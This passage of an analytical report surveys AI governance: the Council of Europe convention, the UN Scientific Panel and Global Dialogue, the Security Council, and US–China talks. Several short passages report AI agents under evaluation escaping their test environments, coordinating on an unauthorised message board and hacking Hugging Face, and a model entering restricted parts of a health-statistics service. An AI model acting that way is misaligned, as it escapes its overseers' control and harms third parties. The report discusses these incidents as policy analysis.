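
| Group | Number | Signed | Ratified | Declarations on private companies |
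|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | Applies the obligations through the AI Act |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 | Norway applies the obligations; Ukraine will take other measures |
| Non-member states in the talks | 11 | 5 | 0 | None |

All five governments that had reportedly threatened not to sign have now signed. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. None of them has ratified the treaty or declared what it will do about companies. The softer text secured their signatures, but a signature only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose before it decides whether to ratify. It does not bring the treaty's duties into effect. The United States looks unlikely to ratify soon, since the Trump administration has rescinded the executive order on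 which its predecessor's negotiating position relied.

Ukraine, a member of the Council of Europe, was the first state to choose "other appropriate measures". Ævarsdóttir had expected every member that ratified to apply the full obligations. Ukraine has not ratified yet and can change its declaration at any time, but its choice shows that members can also use an exception made for non-members.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Once both conditions are met, a waiting period of at least three months follows, according to the Council of Europe. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the October count, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

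The EU's ratification changes little for private companies, because the EU will meet its duties concerning them mainly through a law it had already passed. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

### A weak treaty or a base to build on

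Critics object to the wording as well as the exclusions. In a statement that Ævarsdóttir quotes, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that the treaty's general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead countries to apply it differently. He also regretted that it banned no use of AI outright. The December draft would have required governments to set up mechanisms for banning or suspending uses incompatible with human rights. By March 2024, they only had to "assess the need" for a ban, and each government could decide which uses were incompatible. Separate articles on whistleblowers and on health and the environment had also disappeared.

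Defenders see the treaty as a first stage. As a framework convention, it leaves room for later instruments on particular sectors, such as policing or health care. Once it is in force, states elsewhere in the world can join, and a Conference of the Parties will discuss governments' reports and recommend how to interpret the text. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had wanted a stronger treaty, told critics that similar committees had turned the organisation's conventions on data protection and cybercrime into global benchmarks. Hoxtell argues that general principles may outlast detailed rules as the technology changes.

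The precedents are encouraging, but those conventions were in force, and this one is not. Supporters of a stronger treaty accepted that each party could choose how to cover private companies in exchange for a conference of the parties and a duty to report. Neither exists until the convention enters into force, so the critics currently have the stronger argument.

That could change fairly easily. Fifteen members outside the EU have signed, and four of them could bring the treaty into force without waiting for the United States. A later protocol could then ban particular police uses of AI or set firmer rules for companies, although the Statute would again be an obstacle to a protocol on military AI. If the United States stays out, the remaining parties could also declare that they will all apply the full obligations to private companies. This would give them most of what Option A offered in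 December 2023, at least among themselves.

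## The United Nations General Assembly and its AI bodies

All 193 members of the United Nations vote in the General Assembly, including China, India and Russia, which had no part in writing the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Assembly's mandate allows it to address every use of AI, but its members have divided the subject among several sets of talks and barred the two AI bodies they created in 2025 from dealing with military uses.

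### What the Assembly can do

Each state has one vote. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the votes cast for and against, while important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. The Assembly can set the UN's budget and instruct its staff, but it can only recommend action to governments. A government can ignore a resolution without breaking international law, even if it voted for it.

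A resolution can also open treaty talks and fix their mandate and voting rule. The Assembly can then adopt the finished treaty, as it did with the nuclear test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty. A majority can therefore start negotiations that powerful states oppose, although those states can stay out of the treaty.

Sponsors usually try to avoid a vote, because a resolution that nobody opposes carries more weight than one that passes by 100 to 60. They therefore tend to drop whatever the most determined opponents will not accept. The main resolutions on civilian AI in 2024 and 2025 all passed without a vote, so some of the narrowing that consensus causes in the CCW also happened in the General Assembly, even though no state has a veto there.

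### One model in four sets of talks

The Assembly does much of its work in six main committees, and different diplomats cover each one. The First Committee deals with disarmament, and the Third with human rights and crime. Some AI resolutions go straight to the full Assembly.

Suppose a company sells one general-purpose model. A hospital uses it to summarise patient records, an army to select targets, a police force to identify protesters, and a gang to write convincing fraudulent emails.

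| User | Where UN members discuss it | Main text | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Full Assembly | 2025 resolution on the Panel and Dialogue | Excludes military purposes |
| Army | First Committee | 2024 resolution on military AI | Excludes civilian AI |
| Police | Third Committee and Human Rights Council | Resolutions on human rights and digital technology | Recommendations only |
| Gang | Special committee on cybercrime | 2024 cybercrime convention | Covers the crime, not the testing of the model |

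The texts overlap on human rights. A US-sponsored resolution of March 2024 asked governments to stop using AI systems they could not operate in compliance with human rights law, and the military resolution affirms that this law also applies to armed forces. The March 2024 resolution also encouraged developers to assess risks before releasing a system, which would affect all four users. But it covered only non-military AI, so it did not ask anyone to check how well the hospital's model selects targets.

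### How the limit to non-military AI entered

A June 2024 draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology, did not restrict its objectives to civilian matters. The next draft added the words "in the non-military domain", which remained in the version that governments adopted that September.

The Compact promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and left the details to later talks. When those talks began, the limit was not in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized governments' early views in February. Nor was it in the operative paragraphs of the first draft resolution, which the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced with its comments.

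The non-military wording returned in June, in a second revision that CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates to 4 June. The preamble of this draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), described only the Compact's commitments as non-military. Three weeks later, the third United Nations revision applied the limit to the resolution itself. By 17 July, the fourth United Nations revision had extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The Assembly adopted that version without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the UN General Assembly record, so the limit now restricted what the Panel's forty scientists could study.

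The drafts do not explain the change. The American resolution of March 2024 had the same limit, so many governments were probably used to it. Governments that preferred to discuss military AI in the First Committee, or not at all, had a reason to ask for the limit, and those that mainly wanted a panel without a contested vote had little reason to refuse.

*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in technology policy, objected at the time that the limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. How much it excludes depends largely on how strictly the Panel reads it. The final wording excludes AI "for military purposes", so the Panel can presumably study a commercial model's ability to break into computers, even if armies want the same ability. It could not study what happens when an army connects that model to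 a targeting system.

Excluding military AI matters less for science than it would for an agreement. Evidence that a model ignores instructions is useful to a general as well as a hospital manager, and First Committee diplomats can read the Panel's reports. But if the Dialogue led to a rule that companies must report their largest training runs, the same exclusion would exempt runs for military purposes. A government could then keep a run secret by claiming it had a military purpose, which inspectors would find hard to disprove. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

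### The resolutions on military AI

*Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, the First Committee's main text on the subject, passed the UN General Assembly in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The Netherlands and South Korea led the work on it. It covers systems that support military operations as well as weapons, from before the design stage until the armed forces retire them. By contrast, the CCW experts' final report on autonomous weapons dropped its references to design and development.

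The broad coverage was possible partly because the resolution makes few demands. It encourages governments to discuss the subject and asks the Secretary-General to collect their views. A follow-up in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva. The Assembly's separate resolutions on autonomous weapons leave the drafting of rules to the CCW. An army's use of AI to analyse intelligence or plan supplies is therefore on the UN's agenda but not the subject of any treaty talks.

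The civilian and military resolutions each exclude the other's subject. This prevents them from contradicting each other, but it also means that nobody has a mandate to consider how a model moves between civilian and military use, for example when a company changes its terms of use to allow military customers.

### The Scientific Panel's first reports

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General recommends the members, and the Assembly appoints them. The first draft would have let the Secretary-General appoint a core group of twenty experts directly, so governments gained some control over the membership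 during the talks. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the forty names by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues for a balance between governments, which need assessments that take account of politics, and scientists, who need enough freedom to be credible. The resolution protects the scientists' freedom mainly by restricting their task. The Panel reviews existing research, and its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can therefore report that a safeguard is failing but cannot tell governments to require a better one.

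The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, from the state of AI science to the economy, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also says that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, added that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm.

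A second publication followed on 21 September, about an incident that summer at OpenAI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that a group of AI agents under evaluation had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Panel's brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. According to Bengio, researchers had long warned of three conditions for it, namely a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and all three had now occurred together in a real system. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), suggests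 that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They would have put more weight on company liability, and they criticise how little outsiders can see of the Panel's work. The first criticism is only partly fair, because the Panel did call neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. A call for stricter liability would also have been a prescription, which the Panel's mandate makes awkward. But the Panel chose this incident from many, and that choice affects what governments discuss next.

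The brief also shows that the Panel can study some security questions despite its non-military limit. It could study this intrusion because the agents belonged to a commercial company. If they had belonged to an army, the intrusion would have been outside the Panel's mandate.

### Geneva in July 2026 and the plans for 2027

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that writes technical standards. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners could all take part, and they discussed the Panel's report.

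The Global Dialogue on AI Governance did not produce an agreement and could not have done so. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as a non-negotiating format and note that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. The resolution provides for only one written result, a summary by the Co-Chairs. The ICC had welcomed a non-binding outcome because delegates could then exchange experience without arguing over wording. That is an advantage, but it also means that governments could attend the two-day meeting in Geneva without having to accept or reject any proposed rule.

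*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible", and that a senior ITU official said much the same about binding global rules. The week of the meetings, the ITU launched a separate commission on AI whose members include heads of state and technology executives. The commission cannot make rules, and neither the American nor the Chinese government joined it.

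The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, with a fuller report from the Panel. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs are also to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These consultations are the closest the process comes to a negotiation. An earlier draft, the third revision from June 2025, would have had two diplomats lead talks on an Assembly resolution on AI governance, for adoption before governments reviewed the Compact. Governments replaced the proposed resolution with the common understandings, which will be one contribution to that review.

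The review takes place during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and it may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. Governments could use it to remove the non-military limit, to open treaty talks, or to weaken both bodies. Guterres will have left office by then. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical for the UN's role.

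Camelli and de Mooij want the two Dialogues to lead to a "roadmap" with six annexes that governments could negotiate, including a common method for testing frontier AI. Their plan would give the process a definite product, but it would also turn a discussion into a negotiation. Some governments may have accepted the Dialogue because it didn't require them to negotiate.

### A technology treaty made in the Assembly

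The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024, is the best guide to what might happen if members opened treaty talks on AI. It began as a case of forum shifting. The Council of Europe had adopted a cybercrime convention in 2001, and the United States and most European governments wanted other countries to join it. Russia, which had never joined, persuaded the Assembly in December 2019 to set up a committee to write a new treaty, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions.

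The voting rule for the talks came later, in 2021. The committee had to seek consensus, but if that failed, two thirds of the states present and voting could decide a question of substance. Russia had proposed a simple majority. The 79 states that voted to open the talks were 57% of those voting for or against, which was enough to start the negotiations but not to decide the treaty's contents without support from other states.

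Russia's draft had contained a much longer list of crimes, including some about what people say online. After two and a half years of talks, the final text listed eleven offences, including hacking, computer fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. But the powers to investigate crimes grew to cover much more than cybercrime. Each party must enable its authorities to search computers, order companies to preserve and hand over data, and monitor communications in real time. Most of these powers apply to any crime committed with a computer, and to electronic evidence of any crime. Governments must also help each other collect such evidence for any "serious crime", which means one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

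Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and many technology companies objected to this combination. A government sets its own maximum sentences, so it can make criticism of the president or a same-sex relationship a serious crime and then ask other countries for evidence. The convention leaves most safeguards, such as review by a judge, to national law. Security researchers also feared prosecution for testing systems without permission.

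Defenders point to a clause stating that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, and to a right to refuse requests that seem intended to punish someone for their political opinions. The voting record partly supports them. On the last day of the talks, in August 2024, Iran tried to delete the human-rights clause and lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. But the right to refuse protects a dissident only if their data is held abroad, in a country that is willing to use that right, rather than on a server at home.

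After losing these votes, Iran let the committee adopt the whole text by consensus, and the General Assembly also adopted it by consensus. About seventy governments signed the treaty in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the EU, but the United States did not. The treaty needs forty ratifications to take effect.

The convention reaches further into domestic life than any weapons treaty, which suggests that an AI treaty from the Assembly could cover police forces and companies. But most of the convention's domestic duties expand the authorities' powers over people and require companies to cooperate. Because the committee could vote, a minority of states could not remove the human-rights clause by threatening to block the treaty, but the majority still preferred wide police powers. The same governments would take part in talks on police use of AI, and many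 would want a treaty that helped them buy and use the technology.

### The Security Council and UNESCO

Unlike the Assembly, the Security Council can bind every UN member at once. A substantive decision needs nine votes from its fifteen members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. To impose duties under its strongest powers, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to international peace.

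The Security Council's powers extend to private conduct inside a country. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws stopping terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could impose duties on AI in the same way, such as checks on models that help people design pathogens. It could also cover civilian and military AI in one text, which the Assembly's members have avoided.

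The Security Council has mostly held debates on AI. Britain chaired the first in July 2023, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically on the risks of increasingly capable AI systems. France, which organised the meeting, argued that AI was a matter for the Council because the technology gives more people access to dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise.

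OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The 2004 decision already covers part of Amodei's example, because it applies to biological weapons whatever tools a terrorist uses. A new agreement would add most if it also covered governments or required developers to test for the danger.

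The permanent members of the Security Council disagreed widely. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that France wanted common rules within the UN, while the American representative said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on controls for itself. The United States or Russia could veto a binding rule, and both have given a reason to do so. The Council could probably act on AI only after an attack or accident that frightened all five permanent members, or on a threat from groups that none of them supports.

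UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has no such power, but it acted earlier. In November 2021 its members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, under which governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Council of Europe's convention contains nothing as strong on domestic surveillance. Governments could accept the UNESCO wording partly because the Recommendation is not legally binding. The United States was not a UNESCO member when the Recommendation was adopted. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

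### Universal membership and American opposition

Supporters of the UN argue that only a forum that includes every country can make legitimate rules for a technology that affects everyone. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries have no part in the main AI initiatives outside the UN, and that more than 150 have none of the large data centres on which AI depends. AI will affect these countries whether or not anyone consults them. Interest in AI is widespread. In September 2026, speakers mentioned it in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, up from five in 2022.

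The Trump administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in February 2026 (AFP, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He had told the Security Council much the same the previous September, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the policy to the AI Action Plan, in which the administration objects to burdensome rules, foreign cultural agendas and Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology. China, by contrast, is open to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

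Part of the American complaint is reasonable. Each state gets one vote regardless of its population, and many of the governments voting do not answer to their own people. The cybercrime talks showed that a universal forum can give such governments a treaty they find useful. But the United States also voted against the Panel's members, although its argument about burdens is weaker against the Panel and the Dialogue, which cannot impose any.

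American opposition could not stop the Panel or keep the Assembly from opening treaty talks, but it would matter when the treaty had to take effect. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still make the decisive choices in AI diplomacy, however many companies and campaigners attend. Altman and Amodei can ask the Security Council for common standards, but a treaty that the United States has not ratified would not bind their companies under American law.

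A treaty without the United States could still affect those companies abroad. Its parties could agree to admit only models that had passed certain tests, and if enough large markets joined, most companies would probably take the tests rather than lose those customers. Such a rule would do little about incidents like the one the Panel studied in September, because OpenAI was still evaluating those agents and had not offered them for sale.

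## Bilateral talks between the United States and China

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, but it has agreed to discuss the technology regularly with China. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House adviser Michael Kratsios, who wrote in September 2026 that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Talks between two governments suit that position because neither can be outvoted.

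### What two-party talks do without

Two governments can discuss any subject, since no founding treaty or earlier decision limits their agenda. They could cover armies, police forces and private companies in one set of talks, while UN members have spread these over several. No third country can block the result. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting, two parties would reach consensus 98% of the time, against about 28% for the CCW's 128 parties. Rivals would object far more often than 1% of the time, but each would know whom it has to persuade.

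The talks also have no secretariat to keep a common record, circulate a neutral draft or arrange the next meeting. Each government publishes its own account, and the talks can lapse when a president leaves office.

A subject gets into the talks only if both governments want it there, or if one wants it enough to concede something else in exchange. The choice of officials also affects what the talks can cover. Diplomats and security advisers ran the 2024 talks, but in 2026 the main negotiators were Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles trade. Their talks covered AI alongside tariffs and soybeans, which gave the two sides more to bargain with. But Bessent does not control sales of advanced AI chips, which China wants most. Asked about them in May, he said such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department, according to The Daily Signal's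 *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

Distrust narrows the agenda further, because rivals have little reason to rely on promises they cannot check. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

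### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by" China. China said it had protested against American technology restrictions, and it called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. American officials had already told reporters that those restrictions were not up for negotiation. Each side had raised a subject that the other would not discuss, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

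Biden and Xi had more success when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments, the leaders affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently. The United States had adopted the nuclear rule for its own forces in 2022, but China had not publicly made that commitment before.

The nuclear statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Software could still interpret radar signals, rank targets and recommend a launch to an officer with a few minutes to decide. Neither country can see whether a person in the other's command centre is really deciding or just approving the software's recommendation. Still, both have some reason to keep the promise, because a state that broke it would endanger itself.

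### From Beijing to Shenzhen, 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that they would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. He added that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are in the lead" (*Bessent*, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework. By mid-September, the two governments had put nothing in writing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

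Xi came to Washington later that month. Days before the summit, Bessent met He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump then posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, but hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of keeping AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) takes this as a sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy do not fully match.

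After the summit, each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists, which are so similar that officials had presumably agreed on the wording beforehand. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. But the American list uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese list uses AI. The White House maintains that both leaders agreed to the new name. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so the two governments could later disagree about what their dialogue covers.

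*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up the channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks added that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails", and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump also warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

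The most substantial claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the interview. The broader version is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrower is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who ordered an attack and then let autonomous drones choose the targets would satisfy the narrower version but probably not the broader one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

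None of the four meetings in the table produced a joint text on AI, so the closest equivalent is a point that appears in both governments' written accounts.

| Meeting | In both written accounts | In one government's account | Said by a leader or official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No commitments | US: misuse of AI by China. China: American restrictions | US: technology restrictions are not negotiable |
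| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use; prudence with military AI | Nothing further on weapons | US: first such statement by the two countries |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue; incident channel | US: the name "super intelligence". China: joint prevention of misuse | Trump: leave AI "exactly where it is" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No known commitments | China: keep AI under human control | Trump: "minimum guardrails". Bessent: humans involved in major military action |

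The new Dialogue has met at least once if an exchange at the New York trade talks counts as a meeting. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), published after the summit, accordingly called the November session the "next round". The known subject of the New York exchange was the American proposal on incidents.

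The November round is harder to identify. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the Dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, EconoTimes found that the governments had announced no separate date and that China's summary did not list the work areas Bessent had mentioned. Reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the leaders, not a session of officials. That conversation may have been the promised exchange, but there is no public evidence that anyone compared testing methods.

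The incident channel is also unfinished. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. By mid-November the governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what a country should do after receiving an alert. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

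A June 2026 incident shows why the criteria matter. During an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model entered parts of an Australian health-statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. China might want to know that an American model had done this, but the affected country, Australia, is not part of the channel.

### Which subjects have entered the talks

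| Subject | Raised? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communication | Yes | Agreement to set up an incident channel and speed up work on military communications |
| Nuclear command | Yes, in 2024 | Human control over the decision to use the weapons |
| Military use | Yes | A sentence on prudence, then an understanding that Bessent described |
| Misuse by non-state groups | Yes | Shared concern, no known commitment |
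| Limits on development | No sign of it | None |
| Chip exports | Yes, by China | The United States decides alone |
| Domestic surveillance | Perhaps, in 2024 | None |

The agreements between the two governments require them to give up very little. Neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war, and neither loses anything by receiving a warning. These commitments also depend little on inspection. According to Roytburg, Amodei's proposal to the Security Council put a global alert system last, after narrow bans and ways of verifying them. Washington and Beijing began with the alerts, which are the easiest part for rivals because neither has to let the other check anything.

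Limits on development would require giving up much more. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). A government that believes this will not slow its own companies based on a promise it cannot verify. The Dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

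China would know at once whether the chips had arrived, so distrust over verification does not explain the lack of agreement on chips. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September, yet the Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Washington sees the controls as a way to stay ahead, and Bessent thinks China is negotiating only because the United States is ahead. By that reasoning, trading the controls away would weaken the US position in the talks.

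Domestic surveillance is missing for a different reason. The people under surveillance have no representative at the talks, so the subject comes up only if Washington or Beijing decides it is worth an argument, and at present neither seems to think so. The American complaint about Chinese misuse in 2024 may have included surveillance, but it led to nothing, and the issue does not appear in either government's list of results from 2026. At the UN or in Strasbourg, another government or a campaign group can raise the subject even if the largest powers would rather avoid it.

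Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that the same officials were also negotiating over soybeans, coal, and tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Linking issues helped American negotiators get protection for new plant varieties into the WTO's rules. It could help with AI if, for example, one side offered a trade concession in exchange for a limit on military use. But it could also lead either government to suspend the AI talks over a tariff dispute.

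### The missile treaty of 1987

Two-party talks have produced far more than this. On 8 December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The ban applied to both nuclear and conventional missiles, so nobody had to open a missile to check which kind of warhead it carried.

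The inspections went further than almost any before them. Each side could visit the other's missile bases at short notice. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, around the clock for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Having only two parties made this easier, because each side had to grant any right it demanded. But this also limited how far the inspections could go. The United States at first wanted the right to inspect any suspicious site. When Moscow seemed ready to agree in 1987, the United States softened the demand, partly because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. AI companies would probably object to Chinese inspectors too.

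The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union and, after 1991, the Soviet Union's successor states. China was free to build these missiles and built many. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty if China had joined. The United States and Russia had invited other countries to make the ban global in 2007, but China had no reason to give up weapons its rivals had already renounced.

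The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Its formal reason was that Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Trump had also cited China when he announced the plan in October 2018. Russia's violation might have ended the treaty by itself, so its end cannot be blamed entirely on its narrow membership. But China's missiles gave Washington a reason not to try very hard to save it. The treaty had lasted 31 years by then and had removed from Europe some of the most dangerous missiles of the Cold War.

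### Developers elsewhere and downloadable models

A US–China agreement on AI would have the same gap because it would not bind other countries. China needed decades to build its missile force, but an AI company in France, South Korea or the Gulf could catch up much sooner, especially if it hired people from the companies that the agreement restricted. A restricted company could also try to move its training runs to a data centre abroad, unless the agreement covered what American and Chinese companies did overseas.

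Models whose weights anyone can download are a harder problem. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Inspectors could count missiles and watch them being destroyed, but nobody can recall a published model, so an agreement could restrict only future releases. People in any country would keep the copies they already had.

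This makes Bessent's aim, announced in May, of keeping powerful models from non-state groups more divisive than it sounds. The obvious measure would be to stop companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. American companies that sell access to closed models would lose little, but China uses open models to win support abroad. Roytburg reports that China launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries in July 2026 and presented it to the developing world as a way of sharing the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to others. Open models also have defensive uses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model.

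Open weights would also complicate the incident channel, which Bessent described as a way for each nation to report serious incidents "involving its models". If a gang in a third country altered a downloaded Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital, Beijing might reasonably say that the model was no longer China's.

### How far two members could be enough

The best reply to these worries is that most frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models, happens in the United States and China. Suppose their companies account for 90% of it. The crude measure used earlier for weapons treaties multiplies an agreement's scope by the share it covers. By that measure, a two-party agreement with a scope of 3 has a reach of 2.7, while a worldwide agreement with a scope of 1 has a reach of 1. If bringing in the other 191 UN members would weaken the text that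 much, the two-party agreement is better.

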